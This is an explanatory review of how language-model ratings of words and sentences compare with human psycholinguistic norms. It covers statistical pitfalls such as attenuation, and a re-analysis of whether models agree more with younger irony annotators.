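# Which human raters language models resemble: age, region and the validity of model-generated norms

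## How people and language models rate words and sentences

Psycholinguistics, the study of how people learn, understand and produce language, relies on ratings of words and sentences. Before researchers use a word or sentence in an experiment, they often need to know, for example, how pleasant or familiar people generally find it, or whether people think it refers to something they can see or touch. To find out, they run a norming study, in which people rate many words or sentences on some property. An item's average rating is its norm, and other researchers use the published norms to choose and control their own materials.

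In the past few years, researchers have started asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same questions. A model's rating used in place of a human norm is called a simulated norm. Simulated norms are fast and cheap to produce, and on several properties they follow the human averages closely. But each human average comes from particular people, and a seven-year-old in Spain may feel differently about a word than a student in Colombia. Whose judgments simulated norms resemble is therefore a separate question from how good they are overall.

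### Why experiments need norms

Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, give two standard examples of why researchers need norms. People process a frequent word like "cat" faster than a rarer one like "opal", and a concrete word like "bookcase" faster than an abstract one like "knowledge". If a researcher tests whether people recognise unpleasant words faster than neutral ones, and the unpleasant words are also more common, a difference in speed could come from either property. Researchers usually address this by matching, which means choosing two sets of words that differ in pleasantness but have about the same frequency, concreteness and so on. Matching requires a norm for every word on every property.

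Researchers also study norms directly. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, mentions work that used large sets of norms to show that a word's iconicity is related to the age at which people learn it. Iconicity is the degree to which a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "slurp". This relationship is relevant to theories of how children learn words.

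A computer can measure some properties of words without raters, such as the number of letters or how often a word appears in a collection of texts. Other properties depend on subjective judgment, as Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, so researchers have to ask people to rate them.

### What raters do

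A rater gets an instruction, a scale and a list of items. The Glasgow norms, which cover about 5,500 English words, are fairly typical. Their instruction for arousal, reprinted in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González et al., 2025), is to call a word arousing if it leaves the rater excited, jittery or wide awake, and unarousing if it leaves the rater calm, dull or sleepy. The rater answers with a number from 1 to 9.

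Much of the work on simulated norms concerns four properties. The examples below for valence and arousal come from *AI-generated estimates of familiarity, concreteness, valence and arousal* (Martínez, Conde and colleagues, 2024), a study of Spanish words. The example for concreteness comes from the Glasgow norms.

| Property | What the rater judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | How negative or positive the word feels | "Heaven" is very positive |
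| Arousal | How calming or exciting the word feels | "Murder" is very high in arousal |
| Concreteness | How far the word refers to something people can experience through the senses and actions | "Bicycle" averages 6.81 on a scale that ends at 7 |
| Familiarity | How often people meet the word and how easily they recognise it | "Cantina" (Spanish for canteen) lies near the middle of the scale, by a model's estimate |

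Valence and arousal are easy to confuse. The Spanish study's instructions for arousal give the words for "murder" and "euphoria" as examples of the top rating, although "murder" is extremely negative and "euphoria" is positive.

Some norming studies ask people to choose between words instead of rating them on a numbered scale. For one large set of English valence norms, annotators saw four words at a time and picked the most and the least positive, and the researchers calculated each word's score from how often people chose it. Raters judge sentences on further properties, such as how familiar a metaphor like "Lawyers are sharks" is, how easy it is to understand and how readily it calls up a mental picture. In studies of irony, raters may label each item as ironic or not.

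### What human norms cost

Collecting large sets of word norms has taken 800 to 2,000 participants and 6 to 15 weeks, according to Mangiaterra and colleagues. Sets of metaphor norms have used fewer participants, 60 to 600, and cover at most about a thousand of the unlimited number of possible expressions.

Trott estimates the cost of collecting ten human judgments for each of 40,000 words, or 400,000 judgments in all. At five seconds per judgment and the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, they would cost at least $4,000, or about $5,400 if a quarter of the participants are careless and the researcher has to replace them. That is not a huge sum for a research grant, but it grows quickly. Collecting ratings on eleven sensory and motor properties would take 4.4 million judgments. A word can also need different ratings in different contexts, as "table" does in "wooden table" and "data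 table", so there is no natural limit to the number of items to rate.

Small norming studies take much less work than large ones. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide to simulated norms, estimates that one participant gives about 1,000 ratings an hour, and that for most properties the averages become reliable once 10 to 15 people have rated each item. Covering a whole vocabulary takes far more work, which must be repeated for each new language and property, but the same guide estimates that a model can rate 100,000 words in a few hours. Martínez and colleagues published model-generated familiarity estimates for 773,764 Spanish words and word forms, whereas the largest human set available for comparison had 6,326.

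### How a researcher gets a rating from a model

Researchers adapt the participants' instructions into a prompt, the text they send to the model. Mangiaterra and colleagues changed very little, removing practical remarks, such as which key to press, and adding a request to answer with the rating only. Other teams also add example words to mark the ends of the scale. The Spanish prompt for valence includes the words for "burial" and "violation" among its examples of a 1, and those for "fun" and "free" among its examples of a 9. Without such examples, the ratings may cluster in a narrow range, such as between 2 and 4.

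The Glasgow instruction refers to how a word makes *you* feel, so each participant reports their own feeling. The Spanish prompts for valence and arousal refer to how the expression makes *a person* feel, without specifying that person's age or where they live. A model's response to a prompt that names no group is its default answer, and nearly all published simulated norms are default answers.

The researcher then sends each word in a separate query, with the full instructions repeated. If a model gets a whole list at once, its earlier answers can influence the later ones. Conde and colleagues recommend checking for this by running the list in two different orders. A correlation below about .96 between the two sets of ratings suggests a problem.

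A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and the software then draws one. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives almost exactly the same rating each time. Ratings can still differ slightly because rounding in the graphics processors can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. Most chat websites do not let users set the temperature, so researchers use a programming interface. In the metaphor study, ratings from two separate sessions correlated above .90 for every model that the team accessed through a programming interface, but only .66 to .91 when they typed the prompts into ChatGPT.

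A human norm is reliable if new raters from the same group would produce nearly the same average. Asking one model twice involves no new raters, so this repeatability is a different property. Even near-perfect agreement between the model's two sets of ratings doesn't show whether they match any person's ratings.

The model is prompted to reply with only a number, and Mangiaterra and colleagues also capped its output at a single token, so it could not add comments.

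A whole number is a rather blunt measure. On a 7-point scale, thousands of words would end up tied at 4, while a human average can fall anywhere between the points. The last step gets round this by using the probabilities of the other answers. For each candidate rating *k*, the researcher takes the probability *p*(*k*) that the model assigns to it, and adds up the products:

rating = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

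For the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave the answer 2 a probability of .768, the answer 3 a probability of .195 and the answer 1 a probability of .037. The weighted rating is

2 × .768 + 3 × .195 + 1 × .037 = 1.536 + .585 + .037 = 2.158.

The plain answer would have been 2. The paper calls the three figures log probabilities, but they are ordinary probabilities, which the researcher calculates from the logarithms the interface returns (here about −0.264 for the answer 2). Martínez and colleagues computed both the plain and the weighted versions for Spanish familiarity and found that the weighted one did slightly better.

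Another method is to sample several ratings at random and average them. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) drew five ratings per word at a temperature of 1 and compared their mean with the single answer at temperature 0. The mean correlated better with human norms for all ten models and all fourteen properties they tested, by .032 on average. The temperature-0 ratings were single unweighted numbers, so this result is not evidence against the weighting method. A weighted rating is in effect the value that the mean of very many random draws would approach, so both methods use information that is lost when only the most probable answer is kept.

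### How closely the ratings match adult norms

Researchers usually report the match between model and human ratings as a correlation, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Trott ran the first systematic test, with GPT-4 and English words in context, and found correlations with the Glasgow norms of .81 for concreteness, .76 for valence, .71 for familiarity and .66 for arousal.

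Later studies have mostly found the same order. Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of German words had correlations above .82 with human ratings for concreteness and above .75, mostly above .8, for valence. Correlations for arousal were again lower, but human studies of arousal also agree less with one another, and the team suspects that the concept is ambiguous. The 2025 norming study *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* cites correlations of .72 to .87 between GPT-4o's estimates of familiarity in English and human ratings, about the same range as the correlations between human datasets.

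Agreement with people is much lower for smaller models and for ratings of the senses. Conde and colleagues tested eight models in 2025 and found lower agreement on how strongly people experience a word through taste, smell, touch, hearing or sight than on emotion and concreteness. People rate "lemon" at 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o rated it 4.49, while Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, rated it 0.01. Kriegmair and Wulff tested ten recent models whose weights anyone can download and found average correlations of only .48 to .67. These averages cover fourteen properties, including humour, morality, gender association and five senses, and the prompts contained no example words, so they are not directly comparable with the figures of .8 and above. They do show that agreement depends heavily on the choice of model, property and prompt.

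Language models match human ratings less closely for sentences than for words. In the metaphor study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated .79 with human ratings of comprehensibility, and .61 (English) and .65 (Italian) with ratings of familiarity. For imageability, or how readily a metaphor calls up a picture, the correlations were .65 in Italian and .37 in English. Mangiaterra and colleagues also tested whether the simulated norms could replace human norms in an analysis. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted how quickly people decided that a metaphor made sense about as well as human ratings did, but its imageability ratings did not predict a brain response that human ratings did. For the memorability of sentences and the time people take to read them, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, got very mixed results from prompting alone and better results after further training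 the model on human data (fine-tuning).

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which account for most of the high correlations, date from 2024. Newer models may do better, though Conde and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. They advise checking any set of simulated norms against human ratings before publishing it and, for now, using such norms to extend human datasets rather than replace them.

### The claim about age and region

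All these correlations compare a model's ratings with the average ratings of the people who took part in the human study. Mangiaterra and colleagues write in their discussion that a model can at best approximate an average participant, and that this average represents "only a certain demographic". They cite findings that "LLMs align with the perspective of young participants" and that "LLMs align less with children's and extra-European participants' ratings", where "align" means agree in ratings. They did not test this themselves, and could hardly have done so, because all their human ratings came from university students.

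The finding about young participants comes from *MultiPICo*, in which Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024) built a multilingual collection of texts that people had labelled for irony. The collection includes sociodemographic information about the annotators, which let them test whether a model's labels are closer to those of some groups than of others. The finding about children and participants outside Europe comes from the Spanish word study, in which Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's estimates with existing human ratings, including some from children and from students in Colombia. The two findings therefore rest on quite different tasks, judging irony and rating single words.

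The Spanish paper's conclusion is also narrower than the citation suggests. The paper reports that its lowest valence correlations were with children and with Colombian students, and concludes that GPT-4o's estimates, with this particular prompt, "align most with adults from Spain". The citation generalizes this result from one model with one prompt to language models in general, and from students in Colombia to participants outside Europe.

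## How agreement with a group of raters is measured, and what distorts it

The usual evidence that a model favours one group's judgments is that its ratings correlate more highly with that group's averages than with another's. This gap can reflect a real difference in judgment, but it can also come from how many people rated each item, which items they rated, or how they used the scale.

### From ratings to a correlation

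Researchers split the raters by a trait, such as age band or country, average each group's ratings for every item, and correlate each set of averages with the model's ratings. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, did this with about 220,000 labels from five collections of texts that people had rated for offensiveness or hate speech. In one collection, GPT-4o-mini's labels correlated .67 with the averages of White raters and .42 with those of Black raters.

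Averaging ratings discards information about disagreement, and sometimes the average matches no rater's view. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, give the example of "bridegroom", which averages out as gender-neutral in the Glasgow norms. Raters disagreed a lot, probably because some found the word very masculine and others very feminine.

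### Why more raters raise the correlation

Each person's rating contains some noise. A rater may be tired, or may think of an unusual sense of the word. Much of this noise cancels out when a researcher averages many people's ratings, so averages from more raters are more reliable. Noise also lowers the correlation between the averages and anything else, including a model's ratings. This is attenuation, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula for it, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

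observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the model's ratings × reliability of the group's averages)

The true *r* is the correlation that would appear if neither side contained any noise.

A second formula, named after Spearman and William Brown, gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

reliability = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the reliability of a single rater, or roughly how well two people's ratings of the same items correlate.

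Suppose a model has a true agreement of .45 with each of two groups, its own ratings contain no noise, and *ρ* is .3 in both groups. One person from the smaller group rated each item, so the reliability is .30 and the observed correlation is .45 × √.30 = .25. Four people from the larger group rated each item, so their averages have a reliability of 4 × .3 / (1 + 3 × .3) = 1.2 / 1.9 = .63, and the observed correlation is .45 × √.63 = .36. The model seems closer to the larger group, although its true agreement with both is the same.

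| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation if the true one is .45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .55 | .25 |
| 4 | .63 | .79 | .36 |
| 10 | .81 | .90 | .41 |
| 20 | .90 | .95 | .43 |

The effect depends on the number of raters per item, not the total size of the group. It is large when there are few raters per item and small beyond about ten. If five hundred people each rate a handful of words, each word may still get only two ratings.

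A *ρ* of .3 is realistic. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a project on representing meaning in context, single ratings had reliabilities of .25 to .40. *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words* reports that averages of 20 raters had reliabilities of .91 for valence, .74 for arousal and .69 for familiarity. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these correspond to single-rater reliabilities of about .34, .12 and .10 respectively. Noise may therefore partly explain why models match human arousal ratings less closely than valence ratings. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (Kello, Bruna and Thao, 2025) provides some support for this. Across eleven properties of English words, correlations between models and people tended to be lower for properties on which the raters varied more.

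The same problem appears outside word ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people judged how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of .14. Any model's correlation with the ratings could reach at most about .37 with one rating per image, .78 with ten and .87 with twenty.

Attenuation is especially likely to affect minority groups, because they usually supply fewer ratings. In four of the five collections that Alipour and colleagues used, 4 to 13% of annotators were Black and 62 to 83% were White. Attenuation could therefore explain part of the gap between .67 and .42, but probably not all of it, because the models still matched Black annotators' labels slightly less often when the team analysed individual labels instead of averages.

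A simple remedy is to use the same number of raters per item in each group. The items in *SCRIBE* had between 8 and 20 ratings each, so the team randomly drew eight ratings per item, calculated the correlations, and averaged them over 20 such draws. It did not average the ratings themselves across draws, because the extra raters would then have influenced the results again.

For tasks where people can legitimately disagree, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend instead scoring the model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. In the worked example, the model would then score about .25 against each group. More raters would make the estimate more precise but not higher.

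Neither approach helps if people in one group agree with each other less than people in the other. With ten raters per item and a true agreement of .80, the observed correlation would be .75 for a group with a *ρ* of .4, but .68 for a group with a *ρ* of .2. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the group's estimated reliability. The model's own noise matters less here because, if the items are the same, it lowers both groups' correlations in the same proportion.

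Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, corrected for noise in both the human ratings and the models' answers. They asked four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. To estimate the reliability of the human averages, they split each society's respondents into two halves, correlated the halves' averages across societies and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. They did the same with repeated answers from each model. The correction raised the average correlation across societies between the models' estimates and the human ratings from .23–.33, depending on the model, to .26–.40, so noise explained only a small part of the models' poor performance.

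The correction works badly when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated data with a true correlation of .80 and got corrected values from .38 to 1.72, even though a real correlation can't exceed 1. The correction therefore can't fix a comparison based on only one or two ratings per item. It also treats all disagreement within a group as noise. For a word like "bridegroom", it would estimate how well the model agrees with an average that few raters share.

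### Which items people rated

A correlation also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose a model's rating of each word equals the group's average plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point on a 9-point scale. If the group's averages have a standard deviation of *s* points, the correlation is *s* / √(*s*² + 1). It would be .89 for a list of very pleasant and very unpleasant words, where *s* might be 2, and .45 for a list of mostly neutral words, where *s* might be 0.5. The model's errors are equally large on both lists, but they change the order of the words less when the group's averages are further apart.

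Correlations tend to be higher when ratings cover a wider range, so a study of strongly emotional words can produce a higher correlation than a study of ordinary vocabulary, even if the model is no more accurate. A wide range also makes the human ratings more reliable, since differences between words become large relative to differences between raters. Conde and colleagues warn that when researchers compare two runs of one model, a low correlation can simply mean that the ratings cover too small a range.

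Two groups can differ in range even when they rate the same items, because one group may use more of the scale. Eriksson and colleagues found a related effect on the size of models' errors. All four models had smaller errors for more developed societies, but average ratings in those societies also varied more from scenario to scenario. The models' estimates varied widely too, so they fitted these societies better. After the team accounted for this spread and for how unusual each society's norms were, most of the link between development and error size disappeared, and for some models all of it did. The analysis can't fully separate the effects of development and spread, because the two were strongly correlated (.71).

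Comparisons become even harder to interpret when groups rate different items, because one group may have received easier ones. Alipour and colleagues tested this by predicting whether a model would choose the same label as a given annotator. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of collection explained very little (a pseudo-*R*², a rough measure of how much a statistical model explains, of .015). The figure rose to .213 when they added the label itself, how much annotators disagreed about the text, how readily the annotator called texts offensive compared with other annotators, and how closely the annotator agreed with their own demographic group. Disagreement about the text had a particularly strong effect. The safest comparison therefore uses only items that both groups rated.

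### Shifts in level and differences due to chance

If a group rates three words 3, 5 and 7, and a model rates them 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, even though the model rates every word one point too high. A researcher who takes the ratings for half of a word list from the model and the other half from people would get a difference between the halves that has nothing to do with the words. Squeezing all the model's ratings towards the middle of the scale by the same proportion doesn't change the correlation either.

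Researchers should therefore also report the mean error, which is the average distance between the model's rating and the group's. Averaging the differences with their plus and minus signs shows whether the model generally rates too high or too low. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, the four models in the study of everyday norms differed from people's ratings by .68 to .93 points on average. They also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by .19 to .64 points.

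Kriegmair and Wulff separate these kinds of deviation statistically by splitting each model's rating into a component shared by all ten models, a constant offset for that model, a deviation specific to that word, and random noise. The constant offset does not change a correlation, but the word-specific deviations can lower it. These word-specific deviations accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings on average, with 5% for valence and 34% for how masculine or feminine a word seems.

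Mean error assumes that the points on a scale are equally far apart, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same to raters as the step from 4 to 5. Averages can put items in the right order and still distort the distances between them. The team recommends a statistical model that estimates where each rater places the boundaries between answers. A simpler check is to calculate a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the items, alongside the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

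Even a carefully matched comparison can produce a gap by chance, so researchers need a confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations. Alipour and colleagues resampled the annotations 1,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. If the middle 95% of the results included zero, they treated the gap as possibly accidental. They also used Steiger's *Z*, a test for two correlations that share a variable, in this case the model's ratings. In one collection, the gap between men and women changed direction depending on the sample. The only ethnic or gender gap that held up in all five collections was lower agreement with Black than with White annotators, and it did so only when the team averaged the labels rather than taking the majority vote.

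### What counts as high agreement

A correlation of .70 might be very good for arousal and mediocre for valence, so researchers judge a model's correlation against a human baseline. One such baseline is the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use it to show how well a typical individual agrees with the group. This baseline is fairly low because one person's ratings are noisy. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with the average more closely than 29 of 36 participants did.

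A more demanding baseline is the correlation between two separate groups of raters. Conde and colleagues advise using more than one human dataset where possible. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes the correlation between two panels of equal size as the highest a noiseless model could be expected to reach against published word norms. By the attenuation formula, this limit is too low. If each panel's averages have a reliability of .80, the panels will correlate at about .80, since both contain noise. A model that gave the true average rating for every word would correlate with either panel at √.80, or .89. A model can therefore agree with a human norm better than a second human study does because its ratings contain less noise. Wan and colleagues use the square root as their upper limit.

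These baselines show how well a model agrees with people in general, but for a claim about groups, it also helps to know how much the groups differ from each other. *Taboo language across the globe*, a study of word ratings from many laboratories, compared the correlation between men's and women's averages with the correlation between random halves of the participants. If the two correlations are about equal and based on similar numbers of raters, there is little evidence that men and women order the words differently. A model then has little room to agree more with one group than the other, so a large gap in agreement would be a reason to check the number of raters and the items first.

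### How many raters a model is worth

Correlations are hard to translate into practical decisions, such as how many participants to recruit. Trott (2024) proposed a more concrete measure in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*. This measure, the "number needed to beat", is how many people's ratings a researcher must average to get closer to a published norm than the model does.

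Trott collected new ratings for words and sentences that already had norms. For each list of about 50 to 84 items, he formed samples of one participant, two participants and so on, using up to 500 combinations of each size. He averaged the ratings in each sample and correlated the averages with the published norms. The "number needed to beat" is the smallest sample size at which the human correlations were significantly higher than GPT-4's. The table gives rank correlations.

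| Property | GPT-4 | Average single participant | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of two uses of a word | .80 | .78 | 2 |
| Concreteness | .80 | .67 | 3 |
| Iconicity | .60 | .37 | 5 to 8 |
| Valence | .75 | .55 | 11 |

GPT-4 had the same correlation for relatedness and concreteness, but it took more people to beat it on concreteness, because individual participants' ratings were further from the norm. The number of people needed can therefore be high because the model is good, because single raters are noisy, or both. That number also depends on the type of correlation. With Pearson correlations, no human sample beat GPT-4 on valence, while on relatedness GPT-4 did no better than the average individual.

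Agreement can be compared across sample sizes only if every sample size uses the same items. In Trott's study, some lists had more participants than others, and agreement with the norms varied between lists. As a result, the human raters' correlation with the norms sometimes appeared to fall as the sample grew, although adding raters normally makes an average more reliable.

Resnick and colleagues had already proposed a similar measure, rater equivalence, which is the smallest human panel whose combined judgment matches a classifier's performance. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* applied it to GPT-5 and found that adding people to a panel considerably improved the panel's agreement with the average, whereas averaging several model judges helped only a little. The paper suggests that different models may be less independent of one another than people are, in which case ten models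 are not a substitute for ten human raters.

Trott's participants were native English speakers living in the United States, with average ages between about 35 and 39, while the valence and concreteness norms came from Glasgow. If American and Scottish raters differ in their judgments, the American samples would have matched the norms less closely, making GPT-4 look better by comparison. Trott writes that "which humans" a model represents is as important as how many. His valence figure of eleven raters applies to American adults and does not estimate how many children GPT-4 would match. To compare groups with his measure, a researcher would need norms from each group and new raters from the same group.

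## Irony judgments by younger and older annotators

The finding that language models agree most with young participants comes from one short test of GPT-3.5 in *MultiPICo*. Casola and colleagues reported that the model's labels agreed more with younger annotators' labels in every language, but their tables support a much narrower conclusion.

### The corpus and its annotators

MultiPICo contains 18,778 short exchanges from Reddit and Twitter, each a post and a reply, in nine languages: Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The team hired native speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to judge whether each reply was ironic, given the post. The team defined irony in the instructions as conveying the opposite of the literal meaning, but told annotators to mark it as they perceived it. A full session covered 200 exchanges and took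 about two hours. The 506 annotators gave 94,342 labels, about five per exchange, and 32% of the labels were "ironic".

The team balanced the annotators by gender and, in most languages, by nationality, but not by age. There were 162 annotators from Generation Z (up to 26), 260 from Generation Y (26 to 41), 66 from Generation X (42 to 57) and 13 baby boomers (58 or over). Five gave no age. For the main comparison, the team grouped the 422 annotators under 42 as "young" and the 79 who were 42 or over as "old". No children took part, since Prolific accepts only people over 18.

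### Whether people of different ages disagree about irony

Casola and colleagues first looked at the human labels alone. They used a polarization index, which is high when the people within each group agree with one another but the groups disagree. It starts from the agreement *a* among a set of annotators. For yes-or-no labels, this comes to

*a* = (share of "ironic" labels − share of "not ironic" labels)²

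Agreement is 1 if everyone gives the same label and 0 if they split evenly. If four out of five people answer "ironic", it is (.8 − .2)² = .36. The index for one exchange is then

*P* = average *a* within the groups × (1 − *a* among all annotators)

The paper gives two small examples, with men and women as the groups. In the first, someone posts an accusation that a man is focused on engineering riots, and the reply is "Gotta stick to your strengths". Three women and three men all label it ironic. Agreement is 1 within each group and 1 overall, so *P* = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. In the second, someone curses Zeus for making them mortal, and someone replies by joining in. Two women label it not ironic and two men label it ironic. Agreement is again 1 within each group, but 0 overall, so *P* = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

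(The paper's printed formula for agreement has an extra "1 −" in front, which would give the second example an index of 0. Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures*, print it without the error.)

Each exchange has only about five labels, spread over four generations, so many groups consist of one person and contain no disagreement. This raises the index even if age is irrelevant, so Casola and colleagues compared it with the index for random groups of the same sizes. Grouping people by generation gave values 12 to 17% higher than random grouping in seven of the nine languages, and almost no difference in Hindi and Dutch. They conclude that age and student status divide annotators the most.

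These differences are small, .02 to .04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they aren't necessarily between young and old. Italian and Portuguese each had only one annotator aged 42 or over, yet the index was 14% and 15% above random. Almost all of that polarization must be between Generations Y and Z, which the test of GPT-3.5 combines into one young group.

### How GPT-3.5's labels compare with each age group's

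The team gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same exchanges, with prompts written by native speakers, and asked it to answer "irony" or "not irony". The prompts didn't mention any group, so these are the model's default answers. The team then correlated the model's labels with each age group's average labels.

| Language | Correlation, under 42 | Correlation, 42 or over | Annotators under 42 | Annotators 42 or over |
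|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | .398 | .364 | 62 | 5 |
| Dutch | .172 | .045 | 21 | 4 |
| English | .272 | .219 | 48 | 25 |
| French | .324 | .260 | 40 | 9 |
| German | .377 | .332 | 56 | 12 |
| Hindi | .252 | .263 | 21 | 3 |
| Italian | .415 | .380 | 23 | 1 |
| Portuguese | not given | not given | 48 | 1 |
| Spanish | .317 | .190 | 103 | 19 |

Casola and colleagues write that ChatGPT tends to agree with young annotators "for all languages" and point out that the people OpenAI hired to label training data were also mostly young.

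All of these correlations are low, partly because GPT-3.5 was not very good at the task. The paper also reports its F1 score against the majority label. F1 combines the share of ironic replies a model finds with the share of its "ironic" answers that are right. GPT-3.5 scored .481 in English, where random guessing scored .341, but only .152 in Dutch, where guessing scored .350. Dutch and Spanish have the largest age gaps in the table (.127 each), but the Dutch gap is based on four older annotators and a model that could hardly do the task in Dutch.

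### A closer reading of the tables

Casola and colleagues did not make the checks below, which use only the numbers they published.

"All languages" is too strong. The younger annotators have the higher correlation in seven of the nine languages. In Hindi the older annotators' correlation is slightly higher, although there are only three of them. Portuguese is missing from the results, even though GPT-3.5 labelled the Portuguese exchanges for another test in the same paper. In Italian, the figure for older annotators comes from one person who labelled about 200 exchanges. With so few exchanges, a 95% confidence interval around .380 runs from about .25 to .49, which includes the younger group's .415. Even if the interval were much narrower, one person's labels would not be enough to draw conclusions about older Italians in general.

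The bigger problem is attenuation, because single irony labels are noisy. In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues analysed the English exchanges before the other languages were available and found that at least one annotator disagreed with the rest on two thirds of them. In MultiPICo, the averages for younger annotators come from several labels per exchange, while those for older annotators often come from just one.

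A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If annotators got exchanges at random, a Spanish exchange had about 4.3 labels from young annotators. Those with any label from an old annotator had about 1.4. Suppose that GPT-3.5's true agreement with both groups is the same, and that a single label has a reliability of .3. The averages then have reliabilities of about .65 and .37, and the older group's correlation should be

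.317 × √(.37 / .65) = .24

The actual figure is .190, so noise seems to explain more than half, but not all, of the Spanish gap. In German, the same calculation gives .29 and the actual figure is .332, so GPT-3.5 may agree slightly more with the older annotators once noise is removed. The figure for older annotators is also lower than expected in English and Dutch, higher in Arabic, Hindi and Italian, and close to expected in French. This split is the same for any single-label reliability between .2 and .4. These estimates are crude, since the paper doesn't report the reliability of the labels and it may differ between languages, but they give no sign that GPT-3.5 generally agrees more with younger annotators.

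The paper's appendix splits the annotators into four generations. The table below leaves out the baby boomers, who number between zero and five in each language.

| Language | Generation X | Generation Y | Generation Z | Y and Z combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | .362 | .384 | .271 | .398 |
| Dutch | .045 | .136 | .149 | .172 |
| English | .207 | .240 | .234 | .272 |
| French | .277 | .267 | .278 | .324 |
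| German | .337 | .345 | .272 | .377 |
| Hindi | .263 | .204 | .168 | .252 |
| Italian | .380 | .359 | .259 | .415 |
| Spanish | .181 | .282 | .235 | .317 |

GPT-3.5's irony judgments correlate less with Generation Z's than with Generation X's in Arabic, German, Hindi and Italian, and practically equally with both in French, even though Generation Z has more annotators in all five languages. If the model's sense of irony resembled that of young people, its judgments should correlate most with Generation Z's.

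In all eight languages, the combined young group also has a higher correlation than either Generation Y or Generation Z alone. Attenuation would produce this pattern, because the combined group has more labels per exchange. If the number of labels made no difference, the combined group's correlation would normally fall between those of the two generations. The comparison between Generations Y and Z also fits attenuation, since the generation with more annotators has the higher correlation in every language except French.

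Casola and colleagues report a comparably strong signal for only one other trait, student status. Students tend to be younger, but they agreed with GPT-3.5 less than non-students did in six of the eight languages.

The evidence for an age difference is strongest in Spanish. Both older generations have lower correlations than both younger ones, and the difference in the number of labels doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. There may be a smaller gap of the same kind in English. Even the Spanish gap might not be due to age. The annotators for Spanish came from five countries, and GPT-3.5's correlations with them ranged from .190 for people from the United States to .261 for people from Spain. The paper doesn't report ages by country, so the older annotators could have come disproportionately from countries with lower correlations.

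### Rerunning the test with equal numbers of raters

Anyone can check this with the corpus on Hugging Face, which has one row per label and includes the annotator's ID and age. A researcher would keep only the exchanges labeled by both age groups, draw one label at random from each group for each exchange, correlate each group's labels with a model's, and average each correlation over many draws. The public files don't include GPT-3.5's labels, so the researcher would need a model to label the exchanges again, and could use a current one.

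If the Spanish gap disappeared in the rerun, the number of labels was the cause. If it persisted, the older Spanish annotators did judge irony less like the model, and the next step would be to compare people of different ages from the same country. The confidence interval should come from resampling annotators as well as exchanges, since 19 people are a small sample of older Spanish speakers however many exchanges they labelled. A rerun can't fix the Italian or Portuguese comparison, because each has only one older annotator.

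Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) already use this kind of control in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They matched the density of labels across groups when they tested 23 models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and found that the models differed in how they related to age.

### Later work on the same corpus

A supplementary test in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) comes closest to a rerun. It compared gpt-oss-120b, a newer OpenAI model, with 1,000 individual labels from the English part of MultiPICo, so the group with more annotators had no advantage. The model disagreed with 30–35% of the labels in each of three age bands (18–34, 35–49 and 50 or over), and the differences between bands were well within chance (*p* = .398). When the prompt included ten labelled examples, the range widened to 28–39%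 (*p* = .044), but this was one of 21 tests and was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

There is no sign of a skew toward younger annotators here, but the test is weak. In each age band, between 29% and 36% of the labels were "ironic", so a program that always answered "not ironic" would have made about as many errors as gpt-oss-120b did. A difference between age groups is hard to detect when the model matches individual judgments this poorly.

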